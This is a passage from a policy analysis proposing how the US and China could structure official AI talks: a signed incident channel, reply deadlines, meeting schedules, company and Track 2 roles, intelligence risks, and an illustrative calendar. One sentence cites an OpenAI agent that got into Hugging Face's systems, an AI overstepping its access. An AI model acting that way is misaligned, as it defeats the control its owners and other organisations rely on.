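Each side must also be able to check that a message came from the other. Software can now imitate a voice well, and a third country or a criminal might fake a message to start a dispute. The usual safeguard is a digital signature. Each office signs its messages with a secret key, and the other checks the signature with a matching public key. Officials could exchange public keys in person at a ministers' session and confirm any urgent alert by a second route, such as a call to the embassy. A valid signature would prove who sent a message, but not that its contents were true.

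A duty to reply would be the hardest thing to get. Elmgren and Koh want the channel to be voluntary, though they give reasons to doubt it themselves. By their account, calls on the Washington–Beijing hotline went unanswered after the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the Hainan collision in 2001. Faster equipment would not have helped in either case. Officers probably didn't answer because their superiors hadn't decided what to say.

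A modest requirement might avoid this problem. The receiving office would have to confirm receipt within ten minutes and send a first answer within an hour, even if it was only "We are checking." Both governments would approve a few such replies in advance, so the duty officer could send one without consulting a general. The 2015 guidelines on cybercrime requests, which covered response times, are a precedent.

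An hour is still too slow for the people nearest the danger. A drone boat travelling at 30 knots covers ten kilometres in under 11 minutes, so the captain of a ship in its path would have to radio the boat's operator or decide alone whether to shoot. The channel would help afterwards, when the two governments were deciding whether to respond to the shot.

### How often to meet, and with whom

In April 2024, just before the Geneva talks, CNAS's *A Blueprint for a Functional China-US Working Group on AI* argued that the two powers most needed regular, structured contact. Those talks were never repeated. Two ministers' sessions a year, with expert meetings in between, would probably be enough. More frequent sessions would leave experts no time to draft. Longer gaps would risk turnover among the ministers, as happened when two of the four principals were replaced in the 17 months between the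 two Diplomatic and Security Dialogues.

Companies know a great deal about how AI systems fail, but opinions differ on how closely to involve them in the talks. The Center for American Progress wants a working group on the most advanced AI to include companies, scientists and safety organisations as well as officials, and to announce the date of its next meeting. It also suggests that American officials open with a technical briefing on the OpenAI agent that got into Hugging Face's systems, then take Chinese questions. That would be an excellent way to start discussing commercial AI, because American officials would be admitting a failure before asking about anyone else's.

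It wouldn't transfer easily to weapons. A contractor that sells targeting software has a commercial interest in the definition of human control, and its engineers can't discuss the product with Chinese officers. Companies could brief their own delegation and help write scenarios, then leave the room. The choice of companies would be delicate too. The Pentagon is in court with Anthropic, and one of China's leading AI institutes, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist.

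Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat writing for the newsletter ChinaTalk, suggests the easier step of asking for public comments before the talks, as Washington did for the US–China Board of Trade. Officials would at least learn which experts exist.

Kimmel also asked seven former American officials who had taken part in talks with China, and six people involved in Track 2 talks on AI safety, to rate 12 possible topics for how useful and how feasible a government dialogue on each would be. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance: nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair weaknesses in open-source software. The Track 2 group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. A survey of 13 of Kimmel's contacts proves little, but the difference makes sense, because scholars meet Chinese colleagues who want to solve the problem, while diplomats have dealt with counterparts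 who were instructed not to. A delegation would benefit from advisers with each kind of experience.

### Keeping contact alive when ministers stop meeting

Beijing has more than once cut off talks over unrelated disputes, and it would probably do so again after a large arms sale to Taiwan. Elmgren and Koh would put the incident channel in civilian agencies because military contacts seem to be cut off first. The record only partly supports this reasoning. Kimmel notes that after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, China also suspended civilian talks on law enforcement and climate change.

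The messages a channel carries may matter more than who runs it. China lost very little by halting those talks, whereas Russia has kept announcing its missile launches throughout the war in Ukraine because the notices protect Russia too. If Chinese commanders came to rely on American notices about drone exercises near their coast, they would have a reason to argue for keeping the channel open. Elmgren and Koh also want routine messages, to keep the staff in practice. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) likewise conclude that the two governments need "a habit of talking".

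The founding text could also provide that if either side cancels a ministers' session, the expert meetings and the incident channel continue, and the session is automatically rescheduled for 90 days later. Beijing could ignore this clause, but it would be breaking a second promise, and an official who wanted to resume the talks could point to the new date.

Unofficial (Track 2) dialogues can fill some of the gap. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, counts 12 of them on AI safety between China and the West, according to Kimmel. One group of Americans went to China in late April 2026, two weeks before Trump's visit, to discuss the risk of losing control of AI. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) stress in *Ahead of Beijing* that the visit was not on the government's behalf. If both governments refuse to engage, the Center for American Progress wants other countries, companies and civil society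 to keep discussing the subject until they change their minds. For military AI, such efforts could preserve definitions and personal contacts. They could not replace an incident channel, because unofficial participants can't tell Washington whose drone has just hit a ship.

### Spying and false reassurance

Each side would use the sessions to learn about the other's weapons, and some former officials consider that an advantage. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control official at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told an Asia Society audience in July that talks give Washington "visibility into where China is going" with AI. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes her asking whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them.

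This answers American critics well but gives Beijing a reason to distrust the talks. A Chinese officer who reads it will conclude, correctly, that his questioner wants to know how to beat his system. Both delegations should assume that the other side's questions have this purpose. They could discuss procedures and hypothetical cases, keep performance figures out of the papers, and have a security officer read everything before it leaves the building. Kyle Chan of Brookings, whom EconoTimes also cites, would begin with limited, non-sensitive technical information.

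Critics of talks with China also worry that Washington would mistake a friendly process for safety. Kimmel summarises their case: Beijing gives up very little in direct talks and uses long negotiations to postpone changes it doesn't want. Critics add that either government might simply want a new item for its list of summit results, and that the two may sign a text whose main terms, such as "secure and controllable", mean different things to each. Kimmel calls these "fair points" but denies that they make cooperation hopeless. He would leave export controls to the trade talks, give up on subjects such as censorship, and concentrate on risks that threaten both countries.

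That works better against a bad agenda than against misplaced trust. The more dangerous case is a false alert. A government planning an attack could send a message blaming a software fault and gain an hour while the victim waited for an explanation. Neither military should lower its guard because of a message on the channel. The message gives a commander one more piece of evidence to weigh alongside radar data and whether the supposedly faulty drones have stopped.

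### An illustrative year and a two-day session

The following calendar is an illustration, and neither government has proposed it. It assumes that Trump and Xi choose human control of nuclear weapons and the behaviour of uncrewed craft as their two subjects in Miami. Autumn 2027 is a bad time for a ministers' session because Xi is widely expected to secure a fourth term as Party leader then.

| When | Step | Precedent |
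|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | The presidents issue a written mandate | Reagan and Gorbachev's instruction on crisis centres, 1985 |
| January 2027 | Each side appoints a lead, a military deputy and two secretaries | The Standing Consultative Commission |
| February | The two sides exchange papers on the same six examples | The Brookings–Tsinghua memos on AI failures |
| March | Experts meet for three days | MMCA working groups |
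| May | Ministers approve the format for alerts and discuss a first draft on uncrewed craft | Shultz and Shevardnadze's meetings |
| June | Staff test the channel with an invented accident | The US–China cyber exercise of April 2016 |
| July | Experts review the test and redraft the text | The US–Soviet naval reviews |
| Early September | Ministers settle the text or list what they can't settle | The July 2014 dialogue, which prepared agreements for November |
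| October | Only the experts and the channel operate | The MMCA meeting held in November 2024 after Dong declined to see Austin |
| Next summit | The leads report to the presidents | Rice's visit to Beijing before Xi's 2015 state visit |

If Miami produces no mandate, the year could start later. The order of the steps matters more than the months.

The May session might run as follows, again purely as an illustration.

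| Time | Work | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 9:00–10:00 | Two ministers a side each name one thing they want settled, without prepared speeches | Sullivan and Wang in Vienna, 2023 |
| 10:00–13:00 | Experts work on the disputed phrases in separate groups | Shultz and Shevardnadze's working groups |
| 14:30–17:30 | Mixed teams of Americans and Chinese play out a drone boat accident | The Brookings–Tsinghua war games |
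| Evening | Four officials a side have dinner | The Vienna dinner |
| Day 2, 9:00–11:30 | Ministers take up no more than three disputed points | Shultz and Shevardnadze again |
| 11:30–12:30 | The leads and military deputies ask about each other's conduct in private | The Standing Consultative Commission |
| 14:00–15:30 | Interpreters compare the two texts, and the heads of delegation sign the record | MMCA summaries in English and Chinese |
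| 15:30–16:00 | Ministers approve one shared public paragraph and the next date | The identical wording of the 2015 cyber pledge |

This gives ministers 50 minutes for each disputed point. The July 2014 Strategic and Economic Dialogue produced more than 300 outcomes in two days. Discussing them all in two eight-hour days would have left ministers about three minutes for each.
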